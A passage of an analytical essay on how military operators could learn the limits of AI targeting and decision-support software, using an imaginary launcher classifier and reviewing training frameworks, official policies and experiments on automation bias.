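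Testing a system separately in each condition narrows the disagreement between the positions. A result of 30 per cent accuracy in snow is both a measurement and a failure condition that an operator can learn. A table of such results is useful only if someone recognises which condition applies.

Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of conditions takes many pictures. Four kinds of terrain, four of weather, three viewing angles and five kinds of concealment make 240 combinations. Testing each on 100 pictures of launchers would take 24,000 pictures, and a measured sensitivity of 90 per cent for any one combination would still be uncertain by about six points either way. Van Woerden and colleagues had about 50 pictures of each vehicle for training and testing together. Stein and colleagues wanted to test seven types of vehicle in multi-spectral camouflage but could find pictures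 of only four. Evaluators can generate artificial pictures, but then they have to show that success on those carries over to real ones.

Monitoring the software in use can catch some changes that nobody tested for. On the road, concealment raises the number of alerts from 116 to 206 per 1,000 vehicles. A headquarters would notice that rise even without knowing which alerts were right, but it would then have to find out whether the software had got worse or more launchers had arrived. If people follow up the alerts, they can also measure the fall in precision.

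Missed launchers are much harder to count, because nobody follows up on vehicles the software did not flag. Two of the 884 unflagged vehicles are launchers before the concealment, and ten of 794 are afterwards. Inspecting 100 unflagged vehicles at random would find about 0.2 launchers on average before and 1.3 after. A headquarters would have to inspect several hundred unflagged vehicles to be fairly sure that sensitivity had fallen, and in enemy territory it may not be able to inspect any.

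Tricks that the enemy hasn't used yet are the hardest to test for. Brookings recommends red-teaming, in which people play the enemy and try to defeat the system before the armed forces buy it. If the red team finds a disguise that works, engineers can train the software against it and operators can learn to watch for it. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that a real enemy, with more time and more at stake, won't.

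## What operators would need to know and how they could learn it

Teaching an algorithm's limits requires deciding which facts to cover and how to test whether operators have learned them. Two frameworks by researchers who study military AI are specific enough to build a syllabus from.

### From two frameworks to one list

*The Machine Got it Wrong?*, Holland Michel's short companion to the ICRC study, published by Just Security, applies the study's three ideas (uncertainties, assumptions and biases) to each output. One uncertainty is that infrared satellite images contain no colour, so they can't help distinguish a civilian object from a military one by its colour. Training data can also leave gaps. For example, software that looks for people with guns may not have been trained on pictures of children holding sticks.

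In older software, a programmer writes the assumptions down, for example as a rule that marks anything approaching at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. A trained model will probably follow the same rule if enough of the threats in its training data approached that fast, but nobody will have written it down. In both cases, the operator needs to remember that airliners also fly faster than 300 knots, sometimes towards military bases.

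Holland Michel thinks no system can be free of bias, and that the best anyone can do is avoid using a system where its biases are likely to matter. Holland Michel also objects to saying that the machine got it wrong, because software that follows its code is working as designed and people are responsible for what they do with it. That objection is about blame, and an operator still needs to know when an output is likely to be false.

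Probasco and colleagues start from the whole system instead of the single output, and group their questions under three headings:

- Scope: which uses are appropriate, and which are not? A language model that summarises reports may be suitable for a trained intelligence officer but not for a senior commander, who may lack the background to notice a missing warning sign or an invented fact.
- Data: how do people collect the data, how often do they update it, and what is odd about it? A single sensor may send so much from one area that both people and software rely on it too heavily.
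- Human-machine interaction: how do operators understand the outputs, and what can they and the machine do together?

The two frameworks overlap a good deal. Merged, they give six things to know about any system, each of which an examiner could test.

| What to know | Question to ask | Task for an exam |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Which features of the input change its answer? | Predict which of several new pictures it will flag |
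| What it cannot sense | Which relevant facts never reach it? | Find the facts in a case file that it has not used |
| Origin and age of its data | Which places, seasons and sensors do the data cover? | Decide whether tomorrow's area is similar enough |
| Failure conditions | When does it err more than usual, and in which direction? | Sort alerts into those to accept and those to check |
| Behaviour outside its scope | What does it do with a case it was not built for? | Describe its response to an unfamiliar object |
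| What its confidence score means | How often is it right at a given score, and in what test? | Estimate how many of 20 alerts with the same score are real |

The list leaves out what Probasco and colleagues call human and organisational biases, such as looking for evidence that confirms what one already believes, or cutting staff because the software seems easy to use. Operators and their superiors should learn about these biases too, but they come from people and are much the same for every system.

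### A briefing for the launcher classifier

For the imaginary launcher classifier, the list fits on one page. The briefing below adds some invented details and some advice.

| Launcher classifier, version 4 | Valid until the next update |
|---|---|
| What it responds to | The length and outline of a vehicle seen from above. |
| What it cannot sense | What is under a cover, who is driving, or where the vehicle came from. It receives no intelligence reports, including those on the pipeline under construction nearby. |
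| Origin and age of its data | Drone pictures of open farmland, taken in daylight between May and September last year. No snow, towns or night pictures. |
| Failure conditions | It mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers, especially when tarpaulins cover the pipes. In the test it flagged 40 of 50 lorries with covered pipes, but only 10 of the other 450 lorries. Nobody has tested it on launchers under netting. |
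| Behaviour outside its scope | It has only two answers. It will label a crane or a combine harvester "launcher" or "not launcher", without any warning that the object is unfamiliar. |
| What its confidence score means | In the test, where half the vehicles were launchers, 99% of alerts scored 0.99 were right and 84% of those scored 0.84. On a road where 2% of vehicles are launchers, expect about two in three and one in ten. |
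| What to do | If an alert shows a long covered load, ask for a view from the side and check whether the pipeline company is moving pipes. Do not simply ignore the alert: 10 of the 50 such alerts in the test were launchers. |

The figures for the road are much lower than the scores because launchers are rarer there. In the test, 198 of the 500 launchers and two of the 500 lorries produced alerts with a score of 0.99. At the same rates, 20 launchers and 980 lorries would produce about eight true alerts and four false ones with that score. With a score of 0.84, there would be about ten true alerts and 94 false ones. The scores were perfectly calibrated in the test but are far too high on the road, although the software treats each vehicle the same way. An operator who knew only that the scores were well calibrated would therefore be worse informed than one who also knew the mix of vehicles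 in the test.

Several of the most useful entries are numbers. They are part of qualitative understanding because each is tied to a circumstance the operator can recognise, such as a tarpaulin or a harvester. Someone also had to go through the wrongly flagged lorries and notice what most of them were carrying. An evaluator who had only counted the errors could have written only an error rate under "failure conditions".

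The briefing page is harder to fill in for other kinds of system. Just Security cites press reports that software used in Gaza treats regular changes of phone number as one of several indicators that someone is a combatant. Civilians there also change numbers often, because they lose their phones or their service during the fighting. A briefing could warn analysts about this, but it could give an error rate only if someone had separately checked people who changed numbers for ordinary reasons.

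Much of the page might have to stay blank for a language model that drafts plans. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to drones. Nobody can list the conditions under which such a system fails at tasks it hasn't been tested on. A commander who saw the blank entries would at least know which uses had no evidence behind them, which a smooth demonstration would not show.

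### Why a general course is not enough

The basic machine learning course that Stadelmann and colleagues propose would not enable a soldier to work out that the launcher classifier confuses pipes with missiles, because another network of the same design, trained on different pictures, might not confuse them.

Full access to the model might not be enough either. A UK government concept note on human-machine decision-making, published in May 2024, warns that users may be unable to predict a system's outputs even if they can see its source code or structure. People, including the engineers who built the system, mostly learn how it fails by testing or using it.

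Sometimes the operator needs only a simple rule. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, give the example of Midway. In 1942 the Japanese kept using the same codeword for the island, which allowed American codebreakers to discover that Japan was planning to attack it. The people sending the messages needed to know that they should change the codewords, but they didn't need to understand the mathematics behind their codes.

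The general course is more useful in conditions the briefing doesn't cover. For example, the page on the launcher classifier has no prediction of how it will perform in snow, but it does record that none of the training pictures contained any. An operator who understands why that matters will be more careful when it first snows, while one who has only memorised the failure conditions may check for pipes and otherwise trust the alerts.

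### Four ways to teach it

Written documentation is the easiest method to provide. A force can send the same page to thousands of operators and correct it in an afternoon, and an analyst with a few minutes to spare can look something up. But operators who have read a page may still forget the tarpaulins at the end of a night shift, and the page can't show them what a covered launcher looks like from above. They may also not want the detail. Müller and colleagues cite a US military experiment with planning software, reported in 2003, in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter a statement and avoided the richer but more complex options. Operators would probably avoid a two-hundred-page manual for the launcher classifier too.

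Operators can get explanations of single outputs while they are making a decision. Some image software can highlight the parts of a picture that most affected its answer. If it highlighted a long shape under a tarpaulin, the operator would know that the alert depended on a shape that pipes and missiles share, but the explanation couldn't show which of the two was there. Such explanations may also be misleading, like the justifications that language models make up. Müller and colleagues note that research on explainable AI often assumes users with good technical knowledge.

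The wording of an output can also work as an explanation. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, compare two ways to present the same kind of warning. A system could display a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 per cent of the cases where three named indicators appeared. They prefer the longer version because it describes what has happened before and doesn't present the future as settled. It also lets the operator check whether the indicators mean the same thing in this country as they did in the earlier cases.

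The longer version would be more useful if it also gave the number of cases. If unrest followed in nine cases out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 60 and 98 per cent. If it followed in 90 out of 100, the range narrows to about 83 to 94 per cent. For rare events such as uprisings, the smaller sample is much more likely.

Operators can learn to recognize the software's failures by practicing on selected examples. An instructor could show them a series of alerts, some for pipe carriers and some for launchers under tarpaulins, have them accept each alert or ask for a check, and then reveal the answer. The instructor can only include failures that someone has already found. Operators who have spent a day looking at the software's worst mistakes may also come away thinking that it is usually wrong. A second set of alerts, in the proportions they can expect on the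 road, would help to correct this.

The same kind of material could be used to test operators. An examiner could choose 40 new pictures, half of which the classifier gets wrong, and ask the operator to identify the errors. Someone guessing would get 27 or more right only about once in 50 attempts, so 27 would be a reasonable minimum for showing that an operator knows something about the system. Predicting errors is a different skill from answering written questions. An operator with the practised feel that Wood and Rebera describe might pass without being able to explain their answers, while one who had memorised the briefing might fail. Both tests seem worth setting, since an operator who can predict the errors but not describe them can't easily warn a colleague.

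Probasco and colleagues recommend a similar combination for operators of decision-support systems, with classroom teaching followed by experience. For systems involved in lethal decisions, they add an examination leading to a formal qualification. They cite the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, as an early leader in qualifying its users. They also want commanders to certify whole units, frequently if not continuously, because a qualified operator may still work in a unit that uses the system badly.

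Exercises with feedback come closest to the real job. Hay, a US Army psychologist, proposes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that soldiers and AI be tested together at the Army's combat training centres, where researchers could vary fatigue, stress and pace and measure the effects. They could also compare ways of presenting the same output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes. Hay also wants units to practise without the software, as they do with map and compass in case satellite navigation fails.

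Exercises can reveal habits that written tests would not. Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews used either a paper checklist or an electronic one with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklist followed them more often than crews with paper, and talked less before deciding. Each pilot might have passed a written test on the cues, but only watching the crew work together showed that they talked less.

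An exercise also gives operators feedback that they may never get in a war. But a rare failure may not occur by chance during an exercise. If one alert in 200 involves a particular failure, an exercise with 100 alerts has about a 60 per cent chance of not including it. The organisers therefore have to stage rare failures, which again limits them to the ones they know about or can imagine. They also can't run a full exercise every time the software changes.

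None of these methods replaces the others. A sensible order would be the briefing, then practice on pictures, then exercises. Experiments are needed to find out whether operators taught this way make better decisions.

### Who has the knowledge

No group could write the briefing alone. The developers know that the training pictures came from farmland, and the testers know that the classifier wrongly flagged 50 lorries. But it may take a local analyst to recognise the long shapes as pipes and to know that a company is about to deliver thousands more.

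Müller and colleagues focus on the people who bring such groups together, whom they call integrators. An integrator fits the software into an organisation's existing work, tells the developers how people will use it, and teaches the users to interpret the results. Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, where the users are political leaders, senior officers and their analysts, but an imagery unit faces a similar gap between developers and users.

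To show the gap, Müller and colleagues rate the three groups in ten areas. Users get the lowest rating in three: understanding the software's outputs, drawing sound conclusions from them, and knowing what problem the software is trying to solve. Developers do better in those areas but get the lowest rating in five others, including whether they understand the setting in which leaders will use the software. Integrators get the lowest rating in only one, planning for what to do when things go wrong. The ratings rest on the team's experience of working with mathematicians and AI experts, so they are an informed opinion and not a measurement. An imagery analyst may also understand the launcher classifier's outputs much better than a minister understands a forecast of war.

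Müller and colleagues want compulsory induction training for integrators, minimum standards for the job, comprehensive documentation, and regular discussions between integrators and users for as long as the system is in use. They acknowledge that hardly any education for this work exists. Differences in rank could also stop an integrator's knowledge from reaching the person making the decision. An integrator on a temporary contract who tells a general that the software isn't suitable for a task can be overruled or dismissed, and so may prefer to keep quiet.

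Probasco and colleagues would place a "Responsible AI officer" in each unit, who could do some of this work locally. Like a safety officer, this person would answer operators' questions, pass on news from outside and record incidents. For the launcher classifier, the officer would collect reports of false alerts from many shifts, which is how a unit might first notice that lorries carrying pipes trigger them. A single operator who saw one or two such lorries a month would have trouble telling a pattern from chance.

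### Knowledge that goes out of date

A software update can make an accurate briefing out of date. Suppose engineers retrain the launcher classifier on more pictures of pipe carriers, and in a repeat of the original test it flags five of the 50 pipe carriers, down from 40. If it still flags the same ten launchers under tarpaulins, its alerts for long covered loads are now twice as likely to be launchers as lorries. An operator who had learned to distrust those alerts and kept rejecting them would usually be wrong. Retraining may also create new failure conditions that nobody has yet found.

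Updates may become more frequent. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, sets procedures for developing software with AI's help. If programmers can produce a new version in days, evaluators and instructors will have to work about as fast, or operators will be using a newer version than the one they learned about. Easy precautions would be to put a version number on the briefing, add a short note on what has changed, and repeat the 40-picture examination.

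A briefing can also go out of date while the software stays the same. When the company finishes the pipeline, the pipe carriers will disappear and most of the advice about them will no longer apply. The enemy may also read the briefing and disguise launchers as pipe carriers. That would be a good reason to restrict who sees the briefing, although every restriction makes it harder for the operators who need it to get it.

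### What official texts require

Several governments have committed to ensuring that operators understand their systems, but they mostly haven't specified how much understanding is enough or how to check it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed text. It requires training for each weapon system it covers and interfaces that are "readily understandable to trained operators". It also requires the armed services to test changes made to a system after its initial operational tests, and to watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is unchanged from the previous edition, as Scharre (2023) pointed out in an annotated copy.

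The directive applies only to weapons, so it covers a missile that selects its own target but generally not software that only recommends the same target to an officer. IAPS argues that decision-support systems get little attention because of a mistaken belief that they preserve human judgement, since they only inform the use of force. The directive does quote a principle that the Pentagon adopted for all its AI in 2020, that "relevant personnel" should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". That principle would cover the launcher classifier, but it doesn't define which personnel are relevant or what an appropriate understanding is.

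A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but no new edition appears to have come out. The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon took that view, the directive's rules on training and interfaces might extend to some software they don't cover now.

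The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) is broader but isn't legally binding. By 2024, 52 states had endorsed it, according to Just Security. The declaration calls on them to train the people who use military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments". This is close to what those who favor teaching operators the limits of AI want, but Holland Michel thinks it understates the task, because decades of research have left many questions unanswered about how people can allow for a system's assumptions and biases.

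Understanding has been one of the five ethical principles for AI in British defence policy since 2022. The relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways to help them. The 2024 concept note, which is a contribution to debate and not policy, calls for any system that the armed forces deploy to be "trustworthy, overseeable and understandable". The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons called for appropriate training and instructions for operators in its 2023 report, but its mandate doesn't cover software that only advises a person.

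None of these texts appears to set a test of understanding with a pass mark. Without one, a unit could meet a requirement for "appropriate understanding" by having everyone attend an hour-long slide presentation. The armed forces could set a different test for each system and role, as they already do when they qualify pilots on a particular aircraft. This would answer the reasonable objection that a single examination would be useless for both an imagery analyst and a theatre commander, who need to know different things.

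## Whether operators who know the limits decide better

An operator can pass an exam on the launcher classifier and still make no better decisions with it. People who would teach operators the limits expect them to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice. But those who decide by measured performance suspect that operators who hear about the flaws will mostly reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

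An experiment on whether operators who know a system's limits decide better has to count both the false alerts they accept and the correct alerts they reject. Suppose a system gives 100 alerts, 90 of them correct, and an operator who used to accept them all learns that the system makes mistakes. The operator now rejects 30 alerts at random, on average three false ones and 27 correct ones. A researcher who counted only accepted false alerts would record an improvement, from ten to seven, although total errors rose from ten to 34.

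Experiments also differ in whether participants learn how often an aid is right, why it errs, or which kinds of case it gets wrong. In the most relevant recent study, researchers taught participants nothing about AI, but one group had a military education.

### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point with 702 young civilians. The cadets took part in May 2025 while taking a compulsory course on international relations, whose director offered a tiny amount of course credit for participating. Of those invited, 45 per cent completed the survey. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

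Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. A typical round had three steps:

1. The participant gave a first answer.
2. An adviser suggested an identification. The screen described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing.
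3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

About one round in nine had no advice. The advice was right about half the time however the adviser was described, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
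|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the other group, but both groups rejected correct advice at practically the same rate. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing one error doesn't automatically reduce the other, and stress that rejecting correct advice can be just as harmful. In their account, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

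The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's description. They changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still undergoing testing. For the civilians the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. (A separate summary in the paper gives overall rates of changing about twice as high for both groups, so the levels are less certain than the contrast.)

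The cadets used the sentence about testing, which is a crude verbal cue about an adviser's limits. This couldn't improve their decisions in the experiment, because both advisers were wrong equally often. Using the cue still seems sensible, since in real life a well-tested system is usually the better one.

### How often the cadets really rejected good advice

The figures for rejected advice probably include many rounds in which the cadet rejected no advice. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four rounds out of nine, which gives about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The table covers 516 rounds, so it must include nearly all of these, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

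About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, had correct advice. The cadets supposedly rejected it in 229 of those rounds (89 per cent), but it is much more likely that in most of them the cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it when the AI agreed.

Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and civilians 52 per cent. The rough correction below assumes that their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as their practice answers.

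| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with correct AI advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already right | 199 | 414 |
| First answer wrong, so the advice could help | 59 | 382 |
| First answer kept, right or wrong | 229 | 718 |
| Correct advice really rejected | 30 | 304 |
| Share of helpful advice rejected | 51% | 80% |

On this estimate, the cadets rejected about half of the advice that could have helped them, and the civilians about four-fifths. The same reasoning also widens the gap in how often the two groups followed wrong advice. When wrong advice contradicted a right answer, cadets would have followed it about 10 per cent of the time and civilians about 35 per cent. The exact shares depend heavily on how well people did in the timed rounds, which may have been harder or easier than practice. But the cadets may well have made fewer errors of both kinds, which the published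 percentages do not show.

It is also unclear how much advice the participants should have accepted. On a question with two answers, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, so someone who couldn't check the picture would have done best to ignore the advice. In the easier rounds, people could check, so advice that contradicted their answer was a useful reason to look again, but reluctance to change an answer was still reasonable in this experiment.

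### What might explain the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in military decisions and AI made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. They did not randomly assign people to West Point or to a course on AI. The cadets were better at identifying the aircraft during practice, which could have helped them notice the AI's mistakes regardless of what they knew about AI. The groups also took the survey three years apart, and chatbots became commonplace in between. The cadets were mostly men, while the civilians were mostly women.

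Kahn and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to remove some of these differences. They adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and "AI background", an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. In rounds with wrong advice, they estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The gap remained after adjustment, but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If learning about AI had protected the cadets, one would expect participants who knew more about it to have followed wrong advice less often.

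The regression isn't strong evidence against training either. The knowledge part of the index rests on two quiz questions, which only 14 per cent of cadets answered correctly. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier analysis of the full public survey suggested that people who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, while those who knew more relied on it less. The regression here fits a straight line and could miss a curved relationship like this. Practice score didn't predict the error, but a score out of five is a coarse measure of skill, so greater skill at identifying aircraft remains a possible explanation.

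The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians and also more worried about its dangers. Civilians were more likely to agree than disagree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, while cadets were more likely to disagree, by seven points. Such general doubt could make people check more carefully, but it wouldn't help them know where to look.

The experiment also covers only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when an operator overlooks a launcher that the classifier missed. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure this form because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

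Their study is useful evidence against the fear that officers will defer to software more readily than civilians do. It only weakly supports the idea that teaching officers a system's limits improves their decisions, because it included no teaching and the advisers' errors had no pattern to learn.

### Explaining why an aid errs

Two decades earlier, psychologists had tried telling people why an aid made mistakes. Participants looked at slides of Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and said whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier.

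*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* examined how people use an automated aid when nobody explains its errors. In the study, 91 college students viewed 226 slides, either unaided or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Over-reliance (27 per cent) was about twice as common as under-reliance (13 per cent). It was the more common error at every level of reliability, although the students might have been expected to become warier of an aid that was wrong on four slides in ten.

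*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three more studies with similar slides, run with students at Cameron University. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given the explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

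This partly supports Hawley's and Gallitelli's view that people overreact to errors they don't understand, since the explanation prevented that overreaction. This helped when the aid was good, but the same explanation also made people rely on a bad aid when they would have done better using their own eyes.

Knowing the reason for a mistake is reassuring because it makes the mistake seem less like general incompetence. But the reason helps a viewer judge the next slide only if the viewer can tell whether it applies there. An operator who learns only that the launcher classifier "sometimes confuses objects of similar shape" may excuse its errors and still be unable to spot them.

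The students were not soldiers, and no lives depended on their answers. Still, the result is a serious warning that explaining a system's flaws to soldiers in general terms may make them trust the system more.

### Disclosing how reliable an aid is

A more direct approach is to tell people how often the aid is right. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence research project in which Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this approach with a simulated device for telling friend from enemy. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. The device can confirm a friend but not an enemy, because a target that doesn't answer may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

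The failure rate therefore determines how likely it is that someone who doesn't answer is a friend, and a soldier who doesn't know the rate can't tell how cautious to be. Suppose a soldier aims at 50 friends and 50 enemies during an exercise. If one transponder in five fails, 60 people don't answer and ten of them are friends, or one in six. If two in five fail, 70 people don't answer and 20 of them are friends, or two in seven.

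Wang and colleagues recorded how often participants shot enemies and how often they shot friends. They used these rates to work out how well each person could tell the two apart and, separately, how willing each person was to shoot. They calculated the best level of willingness given the device's reliability, the mix of friends and enemies, and the reward or penalty for each outcome. Someone whose willingness differed from that level was relying on the device too much or too little.

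Participants found it hard to estimate the device's reliability themselves. Those who trusted it more relied on it more, but their trust didn't closely follow its actual performance. When they were told its true reliability, they trusted and relied on it appropriately. This result supports deciding by measured performance, because participants were helped by a number rather than an explanation of how transponders fail.

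However, the experiment tested that approach under ideal conditions. The researchers knew the true reliability because they had set it, and it didn't change. Participants given a figure from a different test would presumably have followed it just as closely, and shot too many friends or too few enemies. Disclosure moves reliance towards the stated figure, so its benefit depends on how accurate that figure is.

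### Showing the uncertainty on the screen

The way a display presents the figure also affects how people use it. In a later experiment in the Canadian project, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson compared ways of showing the device's reliability. Participants told friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when its reliability and identification appeared in the same place. Bryant concludes that the design of the feedback is important to how well people use such aids.

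A recent experiment with aided target recognition, software that picks out possible targets for a soldier, supports the same conclusion. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a simulated battle on a digital map of the kind soldiers carry. The researchers paused the simulation at decision points to test what users knew about the situation. In one design, a label beside each target showed the probabilities of its possible identities. In the other, a dot marked each target, and users had to move the cursor over it to see the probabilities. Users knew more about the situation with the labels, which also ensured that everyone read the probabilities.

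The experiment had a small sample and tested only two ways of displaying uncertainty. Situational awareness also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since someone may know that a target has a 60 per cent chance of being hostile and still be wrong to fire. But the experiment does show that a warning can easily fail if users have to look for it, because some of them won't.

More information on the screen can also do harm. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) note in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* that imperfect target recognition can increase false alarms, reduce situational awareness and narrow a soldier's attention to whatever the software has marked. Graybeal, who worked as a psychologist for the US Army, tested visual cues with soldiers searching scenes for threats. The cues helped substantially, but they helped less when they pointed slightly away from the threat. A soldier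 couldn't tell from the software's accuracy figure how far from the marker to look.

### Knowing where the errors are

To decide which alerts to reject, an operator needs a mental model of the system's errors, because an overall reliability figure or a general reason for the errors is not enough to identify the wrong alerts. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, define a mental model in its simplest form as a function that returns "true" for each case the person trusts the AI to get right and "false" for every other case. In the launcher test, an operator with a perfect mental model would accept the 450 correct alerts and reject the 50 triggered by lorries.

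Nobody understands an AI's errors perfectly, but people can improve their understanding with experience. In experiments by Bansal's team, participants in an online game decided whether objects were defective, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about certain kinds of object. Over many rounds, they learned which kinds. They did better when a simple rule described the errors and when the AI always failed on objects that fitted the rule. For example, an AI that errs on all long covered loads is easier to work with than one that errs on only some of them, on wet roads at night.

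Bansal and colleagues also report that after developers update an AI, users keep trusting it where the old version was right, so new errors in those places can hurt the team's performance even if the AI has become more accurate overall. Their experiments support the concern that an operator's knowledge goes out of date with each new version.

The game gave players prompt feedback on every decision, which is a luxury in war. Written descriptions could supply the lesson without the experience. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about how an AI performs on particular kinds of case. They followed three principles:

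- A description should be actionable, so that people know whether to rely on the AI and, if it is wrong, what to answer instead.
- It should be simple enough to interpret and remember.
- It should cover significant behaviour, meaning common errors or those with the worst consequences.

For the launcher classifier, such a description might read: "Wrong on four in five alerts for long covered loads. Ask for a side view."

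Cabrera and colleagues had 225 people detect fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds with the help of an AI. Descriptions of the AI's behaviour improved accuracy by helping people notice its failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate. Advocates of teaching operators an AI's limits hope for this selective reliance, which bears on both over-reliance and under-reliance.

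The tasks also had very different results overall, according to Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People could see for themselves what a bird looked like, so they could judge when to use the AI and when to overrule it. But they were barely better than chance at detecting fake reviews, and when they made the final decision, accuracy was four points lower than with the AI alone.

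### When the machine is better than the person

The contrast between birds and hotel reviews is part of a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on subjects from medicine to online reviews. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across experiments, they expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a difference of 0.5 would be five points.

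On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but where the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, as in most military decision-support systems.

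This is probably the strongest evidence for deciding by measured performance. It matches what Meehl and Grove found when they compared experts with formulas, and it comes from experiments in which people could see the machine's advice and decide how to use it. On average, we should expect more errors from a good classifier with a less accurate supervisor than from the classifier alone.

However, the evidence has a gap in the cases on which the argument for human judgement in war depends. These experiments usually tested the AI on the kind of case that researchers had chosen for it, while the argument concerns snow, decoys and turretless tanks, where the algorithm may be much less accurate than it is overall. If an AI is better than people on clear pictures but worse on snowy ones, the half of the results that applies to it changes with the weather.

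The evidence on explanations gives less support for teaching operators about a system's limits. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments that showed people an explanation of the AI's output and those that didn't, nor between those with and without a confidence score. Because these comparisons are between separate experiments, other differences between the studies may have hidden an effect. Explaining a single output also isn't the same as teaching someone the system's limits.

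The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The newer systems are far more capable than those in the 2024 analysis, but people haven't become better at combining their judgement with AI output.

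This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone, as was giving people and AI separate parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ in other ways too. The team also checked only small samples of the agents' work. It excluded simple classifiers, so the 2026 figures bear more on planning software than on the launcher classifier. For planning, the more interesting result is the division of labour, which resembles DeWees and colleagues' proposal that the machine estimate probabilities and the commander make the value judgments, though nobody has shown that their division is the right one.

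### What people say and what they do

Asking operators how well they understand a system and how much they trust it may not show whether teaching has worked. Two studies for the US military suggest that the answers would be a poor guide to how operators behave.

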